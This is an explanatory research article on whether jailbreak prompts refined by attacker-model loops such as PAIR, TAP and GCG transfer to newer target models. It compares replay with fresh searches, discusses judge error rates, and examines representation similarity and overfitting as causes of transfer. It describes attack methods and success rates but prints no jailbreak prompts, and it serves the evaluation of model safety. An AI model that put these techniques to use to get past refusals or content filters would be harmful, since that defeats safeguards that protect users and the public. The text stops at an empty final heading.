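# Do jailbreak prompts refined by one language model still work on newer target models?

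## How does one model find jailbreak prompts for another, and what does transfer mean?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Models refuse mostly because of safety training, in which a company fine-tunes a model to decline requests for malware, say, or for help with violence. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) describes this process for early versions of GPT-4. Experts from various fields wrote prompts by hand that exposed the model's failures, and OpenAI used human feedback to make the model less likely to answer such requests. Companies can also add filters that screen prompts and answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, urges developers to expand these filters. To an outside tester, a refusal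 by the model and a block by a filter can look much the same.

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. From 2023 on, researchers used a second language model to write them. This model writes a prompt, receives the target's answer and tries again. The resulting prompts are ordinary text, and they remain available in papers and public repositories after vendors replace the models they worked on. Do those prompts still work on the replacements, and what does it mean if they do not?

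### The PAIR loop

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), the reference example of one model finding jailbreak prompts for another. PAIR is a black-box method, meaning it only needs to send prompts to the target model and collect the answers. It also uses an attacker model, which writes the prompts, and a judge, which decides whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak. For a single harmful request, the attacker loop runs as follows:

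1. The attacker model writes a candidate prompt, along with a short assessment of how it should improve on the previous one.
2. The target model receives that candidate alone and answers. Nothing from earlier tries reaches it.
3. The judge takes the prompt and the answer and returns 1 for a jailbreak, 0 otherwise.
4. On a 1, the loop stops and returns the prompt. On a 0, the prompt, the answer and the score go into the attacker's conversation history, and the next round begins.

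The later experiments are possible because the target model in step 2 has no memory of earlier attempts. Each candidate prompt has to work as the first message of a new conversation, so a researcher can copy a successful one and send it to any other model.

PAIR is designed to run many short conversations: 30 in parallel, each for up to 3 rounds, for at most 90 queries per request. The attacker in the main experiments was Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an open-weight model. The targets answered at temperature 0 (the setting with the least randomness) and stopped after 150 tokens. When Chao and colleagues let the conversations run to 12 rounds, they found jailbreaks most often in the first or second, with diminishing returns after that. Many PAIR prompts were therefore refined little or not at all. The attacker writes a first-round prompt before seeing any answer from the target, and the search keeps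 the prompt if the target complies.

TAP, from Mehrotra and colleagues, turns PAIR's single chain into a tree. The attacker model writes several variants at each step, and an evaluator model discards the off-topic ones before they reach the target and the low-scoring ones afterwards. GCG, from Zou, Wang and colleagues' *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), has no attacker model. It appends a string of tokens to the request and replaces them one by one, guided by gradients that only someone with the model's weights can compute. The weights of closed models such as GPT and Claude aren't public, so the GCG prompts tested on them were always optimized on other models.

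### What the judge counts

The judge's verdicts determine both when the search stops and the attack success rate. For PAIR, this rate is the share of requests, not attempts, for which the judge classed at least one answer as a jailbreak. Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 100 prompt-answer pairs, about half of them real jailbreaks. Three experts labelled every pair, with about 95% agreement, and their majority vote was used as the correct label.

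| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Keyword rule from the GCG paper | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Fine-tuned BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |
| Classifier from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |

They chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, because they considered it worse to count a harmless answer as a jailbreak than to miss a real one, and because an open judge lets others repeat the experiment. But Llama Guard missed 47% of the real jailbreaks (last column). The BERT classifier had even fewer false positives, but it missed three jailbreaks in four.

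Such errors do not cancel out in a comparison between an old model and a new one. With a false positive rate of 7% and a false negative rate of 47%, the measured success rate equals 0.07 + 0.46 × the true rate. Suppose a set of prompts truly succeeds 50% of the time on the old model and 10% on the new one. The measured rates would be 30% and 11.6%, a fall of about three fifths, when the true rate fell by four fifths. This calculation assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models' answers, which is doubtful because a flat refusal is easier to classify than a half-compliant answer.

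Using the judge inside the loop causes a subtler problem. PAIR tries up to 90 prompts and returns the first one whose answer the judge counts as a jailbreak, so the judge has many chances to wrongly accept a prompt that failed. Some of the "successful" prompts therefore never worked on the original target, and their failure on a newer model doesn't show that the newer model is harder to jailbreak.

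Judges' error rates also vary between datasets. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison of judges in *JailbreakBench* on 300 examples, 100 of them benign. Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the jailbreaks, and they chose Llama-3-70B instead, which had a false positive rate of 11.6% and a false negative rate of 5.5%. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, found many more false positives from Llama Guard than from a GPT judge, the opposite of the order in PAIR's table. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, a single-author preprint, Mu (2026) ran six evaluation methods on the same human-labelled answers. In a set of 330 non-refusals, 35% of the answers that JailbreakBench's method classed as jailbreaks were not jailbreaks according to the human labels, although Mu ran that method on a different model from the original.

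The choice of judge can greatly change the reported success rate. With the same GPT-4 version, attacker model and search size, PAIR's success rate was 48% in its own paper, which used Llama Guard as the judge, and 34% in the JailbreakBench paper, which used Llama-3-70B. On GPT-3.5, the JailbreakBench paper reported the higher rate, 71% compared with 51%. The two papers report separate runs, so the judge may not explain the whole gap, but a gap of that size between papers doesn't show that the target changed.

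The crudest judges only look for refusal phrases, so they measure a non-refusal rate, the share of answers that are not refusals, whether harmful or not. Of the answers that the experts in the JailbreakBench comparison considered harmless, a rule of this kind wrongly counted 64.2% as successful jailbreaks.

### Replay, fresh run and two denominators

Suppose a researcher runs an attacker loop on model A for *n* requests and finds a successful prompt for *k* of them. Model B then comes out. One option is a replay: send the *k* prompts to B, unchanged, and count the *x* that succeed. The other is a fresh run: start the attacker loop again from nothing on B, for all *n* requests, and count the *y* for which it finds something. The quantities of interest are then:

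- transfer rate over the prompts that succeeded on A: *x* / *k*
- transfer rate over all requests: *x* / *n*
- success rate of the fresh run: *y* / *n*
- retention ratio: the transfer rate on B divided by the same prompts' success rate on A

Researchers use "transfer rate" for both of the first two measures, which can differ a good deal. Mehrotra and colleagues ran PAIR on GPT-4 for 50 requests and found successful prompts for 30. When they sent those 30 prompts to GPT-3.5, 19 worked, which is a transfer rate of 63% over the successful prompts and 38% over all requests. They also ran PAIR afresh on GPT-3.5, and it succeeded for 56% of the 50 requests. Measured over all 50 requests, the transferred prompts did worse than the new search (38% against 56%), though comparing the 63% with the 56% would suggest the opposite.

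The 38% figure includes as failures the 20 requests for which PAIR found no working jailbreak on GPT-4, even though the prompts it tried for them were never replayed on GPT-3.5. Some of those prompts might have worked there.

PAIR's own transfer experiment uses the narrower base, counting only prompts that had already succeeded on the source model. Zou and colleagues attached each GCG suffix to 388 test requests and calculated the success rate over all of them, whether or not the prompt had worked on the source. They also report an "ensemble" rate, which counts a request as a success if any one of several suffixes works. On GPT-3.5, the rate was 47.4% for a single suffix and 86.6% for the ensemble. Transfer rates from the two papers can't be compared without conversion, which requires counts that papers often leave out. The narrower base suits the question of whether a working prompt keeps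 working, while the wider one better measures how exposed model B is to existing jailbreak prompts.

The retention ratio avoids part of the difficulty, provided that the success rate on A is measured. Prompts that succeeded once on A may not succeed again, because commercial models do not always give the same answer twice, even with a fixed random seed, and a search will keep some prompts that succeeded by chance. The success rate on A therefore can't be assumed to be 100%, which would make the ratio *x* / *k*. The clean procedure is to send the prompts to A a second time, on the same day and with the same judge as for B. If 24 of 30 succeed again on A and 12 succeed on B, the retention ratio is 12/24, or 50%, rather than 12/30, or 40%. If a study replays every prompt, including those that failed on A, the ratio can exceed 1.

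Replay and a fresh run also measure different things about safety. JailbreakBench (Chao et al.) points out that attacks carried over from an undefended model to a defended one give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. That bound can be very loose, since a fresh run could succeed on most requests even when replay succeeds on none.

Timm and colleagues similarly distinguish static attacks, which never adapt to the target's responses, from dynamic ones, which search against a live target. Their 2026 test covered only static attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which they define as a prompt construction that succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of the tested areas of misuse. That is a good result against static attacks, but the test did not include a PAIR-style search on either model.

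### JailbreakBench and its store of artifacts

A replay requires the old prompts, which were hard to get for a time. Many authors withheld them for fear of misuse, and crowd-sourced collections went offline. JailbreakBench was an attempt to fix this, with 100 harmful requests in ten categories, a shared scoring method and a public store of jailbreak artifacts. An artifact is a record of one attack: the request, the prompt, the model's response, the judge's verdict and the number of queries used. At launch, the store held artifacts for PAIR, GCG, a well-known handwritten template and a random-search attack.

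The scoring method fixes the judge, system prompts, answer length and target model, which otherwise vary from paper to paper. The target is a dated snapshot of a commercial model, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, because "GPT-3.5" alone could mean several models. Leaderboard entries include the date of evaluation. Submitters may not use the benchmark's judge in their search, which limits prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes.

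There are also 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, to check whether a model refuses too much. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of them, compared with 9% for Vicuna, another open model. Without this check, a newer model that refuses nearly everything near a sensitive topic would look like a success for safety training when old jailbreak prompts are replayed on it.

Because the artifacts are public, anyone can send the same prompts to a model that did not exist when the attack ran, score the answers by the same rule and compare the results. In an early re-test after releasing the artifacts, Chao and colleagues found that GCG's success rate on the GPT models had fallen to about 5%, which they attributed to likely safety patches.

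That drop also shows a weakness of testing with public prompts. Publishing them lets outsiders repeat a test, but it also lets developers prepare their models for it. The JailbreakBench team shared its artifacts with leading AI companies before publication and hoped that developers would fine-tune on them. Timm and colleagues mostly adapt published attacks instead of copying them, because they expect providers to have patched the exact wording of anything widely circulated.

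## Do prompts found on one vendor's model work on another's?

Chao and colleagues tested this on models from early 2024. They took the prompts that PAIR had used to jailbreak GPT-4 and Vicuna and sent them unchanged to the other models in a group of seven from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the team behind Vicuna. They had also run PAIR from scratch on each of the seven, so the replayed prompts can be compared with a fresh run on the same model. These models are long out of date and their individual success rates are of little use now, but the comparison between replayed prompts and fresh runs is still of interest.

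### PAIR's transfer test

| Target model | Fresh run: requests out of 100 | GPT-4 prompts: transfer rate | GPT-4 prompts: requests covered | Vicuna prompts: transfer rate | Vicuna prompts: requests covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88 | 71% | 34 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 51 | 65% | 31 | 52% | 46 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | – | – | 27% | 24 |
| Gemini-Pro | 73 | 44% | 21 | 25% | 22 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
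| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The transfer rates are calculated only from prompts that had worked on the source model, 48 for GPT-4 and 88 for Vicuna. Multiplying each rate by the matching number of prompts gives the number of requests covered.

About 31 of the 48 GPT-4 prompts (65%) worked on GPT-3.5. A fresh run against GPT-3.5 found jailbreaks for 51 of the 100 requests, which is a lower percentage but 20 more requests. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from the same company, so this result is not evidence of transfer between vendors. Between commercial models from different companies, only the replay of GPT-4 prompts on Gemini-Pro had much success. It worked for 21 requests, while a fresh run against Gemini-Pro worked for 73.

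Which source model looks better also depends on whether success is counted per prompt found or over all 100 requests. Prompts found on GPT-4 transferred more often than those found on Vicuna, at 65% against 52% on GPT-3.5 and 44% against 25% on Gemini. But PAIR had found prompts for far more requests on Vicuna, so over all 100 requests, the Vicuna prompts worked for more on GPT-3.5 (46 against 31) and about as many on Gemini (22 against 21). Selection probably explains the GPT-4 prompts' higher transfer rates. A prompt that gets past GPT-4 has passed a harder test than one that gets past Vicuna, and the 48 requests with GPT-4 prompts may be ones that most models answer more readily. The transfer rates don't show how much each effect contributes.

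A fresh run also gets many more tries than a replay, which sends one prompt per request. On GPT-3.5, successful searches took 33 queries on average and failed ones used all 90 allowed, so the fresh run needed roughly 6,100 queries to find 51 jailbreaks. The replay produced 31 jailbreaks from 48 queries, though finding those prompts had already taken thousands of queries on GPT-4. A replay can therefore succeed on fewer requests than a fresh run even when most of the prompts carry over.

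PAIR's prompts almost never transferred to Llama-2 or the two Claude models, but fresh PAIR runs against those models did hardly better. They succeeded for 4 requests on Llama-2, 3 on Claude Instant and none on Claude 2.1, where PAIR used all 9,000 queries it was allowed. Since a direct search against Claude 2.1 found nothing, the failure of prompts from GPT-4 there is weak evidence that PAIR's prompts only suit the model they came from. The samples are also small, and one success in 48 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11% (95% confidence interval).

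Chao and colleagues also tested GCG's token strings, which they had optimized on Vicuna, on other models. On GPT-4, 4% of these worked, compared with 27% of PAIR's Vicuna prompts, and on Gemini 4% compared with 25%. GCG did slightly better on GPT-3.5, with 57% against 52%, but it is unclear what GCG's percentages are out of. According to the table's caption, they cover only prompts that worked on Vicuna, of which GCG had 56, but elsewhere the paper lists the same 57% and 4% beside rates over all 100 requests. GCG therefore succeeded on either 32 or 57 requests on GPT-3.5, compared with 46 for PAIR, so either method could be ahead. On GPT-4, PAIR did better either way, succeeding on 24 requests compared with at most 4 for GCG.

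Chao and colleagues also sent ten popular handwritten jailbreak templates to every model. On average, a template succeeded for 56% of requests on Vicuna, 20% on GPT-3.5, 17% on Gemini and 3% on GPT-4. The prompts PAIR found on GPT-4 succeeded for 34 of the same 100 requests on Vicuna, 31 on GPT-3.5 and 21 on Gemini. They did better than the average template on GPT-3.5, slightly better on Gemini and clearly worse on Vicuna.

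These results don't give a retention ratio, because Chao and colleagues left out the cases in which the source and target are the same model. They therefore report no second success rate for the 48 prompts on GPT-4 itself.

### How much do the prompts add to a plain request?

PAIR's transfer table has no control for requests the target would have answered anyway. If a model complies when asked directly, a replayed prompt counts as a success even though no jailbreak was needed. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this direct compliance in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, also known as JailbreakRadar. They wrote or selected 160 questions, ten for each of 16 categories of prohibited use, and sent them to eight models both directly and through 17 attack methods. GPT-4 judged the answers fairly leniently, and its verdicts matched human labels on 95% of a sample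 of 640 answers.

For the transfer test, they used nine of the methods to generate prompts on Vicuna-7B, then replayed those prompts on the other seven models. The rates appear to cover all 160 questions, including those on which the attack had failed on Vicuna. The table compares the results for PAIR and its tree-based variant, TAP, with those for plain questions and fresh runs.

| Target model | Plain question | PAIR replay | PAIR fresh run | TAP replay | TAP fresh run |
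|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3 | 38% | 44% | 54% | 56% | 76% |
| Llama-2 | 31% | 24% | 48% | 34% | 44% |
| Llama-3 | 39% | 27% | 46% | 35% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1 | 39% | 28% | 41% | 30% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 43% | 62% | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 40% | 80% | 63% | 71% |
| PaLM 2 | 47% | 56% | 78% | 73% | 74% |
| Average | 39% | 38% | 58% | 52% | 62% |

On average, the replayed PAIR prompts did no better than the plain questions, and on four of the seven models they did worse. TAP's prompts transferred much better, beating the plain questions by 25 points or more on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 (Google's predecessor to Gemini). On PaLM 2, replayed TAP prompts did almost exactly as well as a fresh run. PAIR and TAP are similar methods, and their fresh runs scored within four points of each other on average, so similar success in fresh runs doesn't guarantee similar transfer.

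PAIR's prompts did little better on GPT-4 than the plain questions did. The prompts succeeded for 40% of questions, but GPT-4 answered 38% with no jailbreak. PAIR had succeeded for 76% of questions on Vicuna, which gives a retention ratio of 53%. That ratio overstates how well the prompts transferred, because it includes questions GPT-4 would have answered anyway.

Vicuna is also an odd source for such a test. Chu and colleagues note that its developers added no specific safeguards during fine-tuning, and it answered 52% of the plain questions, so PAIR had little or no refusal to overcome for about half the set. On Vicuna, a search that stops at the first success will often return a prompt that would not get past a stricter model.

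The averages hide a split between kinds of question. In six of the 16 categories, among them political campaigning, adult content and unlicensed professional advice, the seven target models answered at least 79% of plain questions. In the other ten, which include malware, terrorism and physical harm, they mostly refused. Averaging the published category rates within each group, over all nine attack methods, gives:

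| Categories | Plain question | Replayed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Six that models mostly answer | 84% | 69% |
| Ten that models mostly refuse | 12% | 26% |

The replayed prompts more than doubled the success rate on questions the models usually refuse, but lowered it on questions they usually answer. Some of that drop may occur because models detect the style of a jailbreak, as Chu and colleagues suggest for the Llama series, and some because the rewritten prompts lead the answer away from the question. The gains and losses largely cancel out in an overall average.

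Even the 26% varies widely by model. For terrorist content, the nine methods averaged 2% on Llama-2 and 0% on Llama-3, compared with 19% on GPT-3.5. TAP's replayed prompts did far better than average, succeeding for 63% of the terrorism questions on GPT-3.5 and 60% on GPT-4, although each category has only ten questions. The low figures for Llama-2 are closer to those of Chao and colleagues than the headline rates are. PAIR's Vicuna prompts reached 24% on Llama-2 in one study and 1% in the other, but much of the 24% must come from questions that Llama-2 answers without a jailbreak.

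A low transfer rate also doesn't show that a model resists jailbreaks in general. Another attack in the comparison, a random search that starts from a handwritten template, succeeded for 88% of questions when Chu and colleagues ran it directly on Llama-2, but for 21% when they replayed prompts it had found on Vicuna. On Llama-3, the attack succeeded for 88% in a fresh run and 36% in a replay.

### PAIR as a baseline in later papers

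Two papers from 2025 use PAIR as a baseline for their own new attacks. Both add newer target models, but neither runs PAIR in its original set-up.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, tested PAIR on six models, the newest of which was o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. They used 520 requests from AdvBench, the collection that came with GCG. Their "attack success rate" is the share of answers that contain no phrase from a list of refusals, so it measures only non-refusal. Their harmfulness score is a grade from 1 to 5, assigned by GPT-3.5. A 1 is a refusal or a safe redirection, and a 2 is a warning or some general information. Only answers graded 4 or 5 contain clearly prohibited content.

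| Target model | PAIR: non-refusal rate | PAIR: average harmfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 56.2% | 1.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 2.42 |
| Vicuna-13B | 79.6% | 1.89 |
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 2.16 |
| o1-preview | 72.1% | 1.77 |

On o1-preview, PAIR's prompts avoided a refusal 72.1% of the time, but the average harmfulness was only 1.77, so most of the non-refusals must have been mild. Answers with clearly prohibited content are graded 4 or 5, at least 3 points above the minimum of 1. Because the average was 0.77 above the minimum, at most 26% of the graded answers can have contained such content. The true share is probably lower, since answers graded 2 or 3 also raise the average. On a second set of 100 requests, the non-refusal rate was 54% and the average harmfulness was 1.40, so at most 13% of the graded answers can have contained clearly prohibited content.

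A newer model can be easier to jailbreak by non-refusal rate but harder by harmfulness score. With GCG's prompts, o1-preview refused less often than GPT-4 (43.3% non-refusals compared with 27.2%), but its answers scored lower for harmfulness (1.53 compared with 1.80).

It is unclear whether PAIR's 72.1% is a transfer rate. Lin and colleagues say the attacks were generated on Llama-2-7B-Chat and then transferred to the targets, which would be a replay. But they also report that PAIR needed an average of 8.4 queries to jailbreak the target, and they separately test their own attack with a single query to the target. If PAIR had several attempts per request, the target's refusals helped to choose the prompt, and the 72.1% falls somewhere between a replay and a fresh run.

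The prompts were also weak to begin with. Lin and colleagues removed the judge from PAIR's loop, and their source model is one on which PAIR succeeded for only 4 requests in 100 when Chao and colleagues tested it. Many of the prompts had probably never produced a harmful answer on any model, so the results can't show how well working jailbreaks transfer to another vendor's model.

The second paper, *GUARD*, does clearly replay prompts on other models. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned government guidelines on AI from the EU, the UK and the US into questions that a model should refuse. When a model refused a question, they tried to jailbreak it, with PAIR among the baselines. They ran PAIR directly on each target model, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker, GPT-3.5 as the judge and at most 60 queries per question. They then saved the prompts for each model and question and applied them to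 other models.

Jin and colleagues report that PAIR's prompts from Vicuna-13B succeeded 17.4% of the time on Llama-2-7B, and that a transfer to GPT-3.5 succeeded 27.8% of the time. They chose these two results as examples of sharp drops, to contrast PAIR with their own method, so neither should be taken as PAIR's typical transfer rate. In their method, language models write and revise a role-play scenario around the question, and its success rate stayed above 60% in every transfer. Their method is also an attacker loop, so low transfer isn't a general property of such loops. The comparison favours their method, though, because PAIR had a smaller search than in its original paper and success was judged by a rule they had designed for their own attack.

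The newest commercial models in the two papers are o1-preview, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all released in 2024 or early 2025. FAR.AI's 2026 test covered current models, but it mostly adapted published attacks, so its results don't measure how often prompts from one vendor's model work unchanged on another's.

### Four rates for one pair of models

All four research groups tried PAIR prompts from Vicuna on the same model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their success rates range from 1% to 84%. Lin and colleagues ran their test as a side experiment with 100 requests.

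| Study | Requests in the base | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | 88 with a prompt that worked on Vicuna | Llama Guard finds a jailbreak | 1% |
| Jin and colleagues | Questions based on government guidelines | Answer differs enough from a refusal | 17.4% |
| Chu and colleagues | 160 questions, apparently all | GPT-4 finds the requested content | 24% |
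| Lin and colleagues | 100 requests | No listed refusal phrase | 84% |

Differences in which prompts each paper counted can't explain this spread. Chao and colleagues counted only prompts that had already worked on Vicuna, which should raise their rate, yet it is the lowest. The requests and the rules for success matter more. The 24% is lower than the 31% that Llama-2 reached on the same questions without any jailbreak. The 84% came with an average harmfulness of 2.36, so at most 45% of the graded answers could have contained clearly prohibited content, and PAIR may have had more than one attempt at each request. Jin and colleagues started from questions that the source model had refused, which removes some of the easy successes, but an answer can differ from a refusal without being harmful.

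The 1% rate is the best estimate of how often a working PAIR prompt carried over from Vicuna to Llama-2. It is the only one of the four rates that clearly comes from replaying prompts already judged successful on Vicuna and checking the responses for harmful content. Llama Guard misses some jailbreaks, so the true rate may be about 2%.

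## Why would a prompt tuned to one model work on another?

When Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR, they suggested that language models may have the same weaknesses because they learn from similar data, and that a prompt made of meaningful text may exploit those weaknesses in several models at once. This would explain why PAIR's prompts carried over from Vicuna to GPT-4 more often than GCG's token strings did, but their experiments didn't test the conjecture.

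*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts a 2019 finding by Ilyas and colleagues that different image classifiers tend to learn similar fragile features, so an attack on one can also work on others. If the same is true of language models, jailbreak prompts should transfer most often between models that process text in similar ways. Testing this requires measuring how similar two models are.

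### Measuring the similarity of two models

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Prompts that the model treats as similar have representations that lie close together, so researchers can compare two models by checking whether the same prompts are close together in both. Comparing the lists number by number would be meaningless, because Llama-3 8B uses 4,096 numbers per token and Llama-3 70B uses 8,192, and the tenth number in one has no particular link to the tenth in the other.

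Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how similarly 20 open-weight models represent the same instructions. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers ran 10,000 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the representation of the last token about 80% of the way through the layers. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest representations in that model. They calculated the similarity of two models by dividing the number of these pairings that appear in both models by the number that appear in at least one.

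If two models share an average of *m* neighbours out of 100, their similarity is *m* / (200 − *m*). Models that share half their neighbours score 0.33, and models that agree only by chance score about 0.005. Few pairs in the study scored above 0.5, which corresponds to 67 shared neighbours.

The harmless instructions were chosen to keep the score independent of how each model refuses. The 80% depth was the one that best predicted transfer, so the score may predict transfer slightly less well on new models than it does here.

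### Does similarity predict transfer?

Angell and colleagues used a fixed set of jailbreaks from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that applies 33 attack strategies to 313 harmful requests. The strategies include PAIR, role-play templates, ciphers and GCG suffixes. They sent all 10,329 prompts to every model ten times, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. A prompt's strength on the source model is its average score over the ten answers. The prompt succeeds on the target model if at least one of the ten answers scores 0.5 or higher.

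For nearly one prompt in five, the best and worst of the ten answers were a full point apart, the largest gap possible. Replaying such a prompt only once could easily give the wrong impression of whether it still works.

The "source" here is the model on which they measured strength. They did not search for these prompts on that model, so the test leaves out the selection that happens when PAIR keeps a prompt because it worked once.

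For each pair of models, the study used a measure called AUROC to calculate how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, so high similarity went with predictable transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also had a high AUROC. In a talk on the study, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose, and the paper gives no correlation coefficient. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, which makes 15 distinct pairs.

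The AUROC also doesn't measure how many prompts transfer. If 200 prompts work on an old model and a stricter new model complies with only the 20 strongest, the AUROC is a perfect 1 even though 90% of the prompts no longer work. Angell and colleagues describe similar models as more vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, but their measure only shows that a prompt's strength on one model helps to rank it on the other.

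The conference version of the study gives more direct support to the PAIR conjecture. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) report that persona-style jailbreaks, which are written in natural language, transferred far more often than ciphers. They argue that natural language exploits what models have in common, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. Another, simpler explanation is that some models can't read the cipher. In his talk, Angell gave the example of a model that misunderstood a request written without vowels and answered harmlessly.

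### What the distillation experiment adds

Similarity and transfer could have a common cause. Angell pointed out that models from the same family were more similar than models from different families, and that developers may have trained them on the same data or trained one on another's outputs. To test whether similarity itself affects transfer, Angell and colleagues changed it deliberately through distillation, training a student model on a teacher model's answers to harmless instructions. They also included refusals written by the student so that it would keep its safety training.

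They did this with three pairs of models from different families, and similarity rose each time. With Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to sharing about 59.

They then tested transfer from the student to the teacher in two ways. With the fixed set of prompts, those that were strong on the student succeeded more often on the teacher than they had before distillation. Since neither the prompts nor the teacher had changed, the rise can only come from a change in which prompts counted as strong on the student. Perhaps the student had become a better guide to the teacher's weaknesses. It may also have become stricter in general, leaving fewer but more powerful prompts. Angell described a case that fits both explanations. A well-known role-play template worked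 very well on Qwen-2.5 7B but not on its teacher, Llama-3.1 8B, and after distillation the student began to refuse it too.

The other test largely avoids this problem because it produces new prompts. They ran GCG on each student before and after distillation, and the prompts found after distillation transferred better in all three pairs. This is the study's best evidence that similarity contributes to transfer, though it comes from a gradient-based attack and not from an attacker loop like PAIR. The test also lacks a comparison with students trained on another model's answers, which would show whether the prompts transferred better because the students became more like this particular teacher.

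In 2025, Angell and colleagues wrote that the added similarity "causally improves" transfer. The 2026 abstract has a weaker claim, that increasing similarity "systematically increases transfer", which is closer to what three pairs can support.

### Overfitting to the source model

Lin and colleagues argue that jailbreaks often fail to transfer because the search overfits, finding text that suits the source model's exact parameters and loses its effect when those parameters change.

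As evidence, they measured how much each part of a prompt affects how the model interprets the user's intent. They had the model complete a short sentence about the intent, removed parts of the prompt one at a time, and recorded how much the model's prediction changed. They did this for only one request, about building a bomb, with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the source and Llama-2-13B-Chat as the target.

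| Part of the prompt | Share of influence on source | Share of influence on target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request: the two words that reveal the intent | 58% | 58% |
| PAIR prompt: the same two words | 21% | 36% |
| PAIR prompt: text added around the request | 67% | 43% |
| GCG prompt: the same two words | 15% | 26% |
| GCG prompt: added tokens | 63% | 35% |

The added text drew influence away from the two revealing words more on the source model than on the target. The effect also depended on how the text was arranged. Swapping the parts before and after the request in the PAIR prompt reduced the added text's share of influence on the source model from 67% to 49%.

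Lin and colleagues conclude that the target model refused because it could focus on the harmful words again. Their numbers only partly support this. The added text clearly lost influence on the target model, but in the PAIR prompt the word "a" also gained influence, rising from 12% to 21%, more than either of the harmful words had. The target did not single out the harmful words as it did in the plain request.

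Overfitting is a more natural explanation for GCG than for PAIR, which has no access to the source model's parameters and often refines its prompts little or not at all. PAIR can still overfit in a weaker sense, because it keeps a prompt that happened to work on that model.

The two explanations are compatible, because a prompt can work partly through a weakness that many models share and partly through one that only the source model has. The failed transfer between Llama-2-7B and 13B shows that a prompt can fail to transfer even between closely related models. This single failure doesn't contradict Angell's result, which concerns averages over thousands of prompts.

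### Why text can transfer at all

Image jailbreaks for vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, have mostly failed to transfer to other models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the contrast with text jailbreaks to where the attack enters the model. A change to the input can affect many models in the same way, while a change made directly to a model's representations usually affects only that model.

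A simple case proves that the same change to an input can affect two networks equally even if they represent the input differently. Network A computes the output *w* · φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) is its representation of the input *x* and *w* is a list of weights. Network B uses the representation *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every input, and replacing *x* with *x* + δ changes both outputs equally.

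Suppose an attacker adds δ to the representation instead. This changes A's output by *w* · δ but B's output by *w* · *Q*δ. If *Q* is a random rotation and δ is the best attack of its size on A, the change in B's output is equally likely to help or hinder the attack. With representations of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-3 8B, the average size of that change is only about 1% of the change in A's output.

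The proof assumes that the two networks behave identically on every input, so by definition an input attack that works on one also works on the other. Real models differ in what they refuse, so the proof shows why prompts can transfer but not how often they will.

Gupta and colleagues attacked eight language models with soft prompts, lists of numbers that are inserted directly into the model and have no equivalent in words. These prompts often worked on the model under attack but rarely on others, except where the models' representations were closely aligned. For comparison with text prompts, they relied on Zou and colleagues' GCG results.

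One experiment ran new text attacks on 16 vision-language models without showing them any images. Each GCG suffix was optimized on two models and tested on the other 14. The success rate of a single attack ranged from 0% on some of these models to 100% on others. Attacks seemed to transfer better to models built on the same language model as the ones used for optimization, while sharing a vision component made little or no difference.

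PAIR's prompts are ordinary text, so they are the kind of attack that can transfer. But the range from 0% to 100% shows that a shared input format is far from enough. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the study, the deciding factor for attacks that don't enter as text is how well the models' internal representations align. This alignment is close to the similarity that Angell and colleagues measured.

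### One weakness or several?

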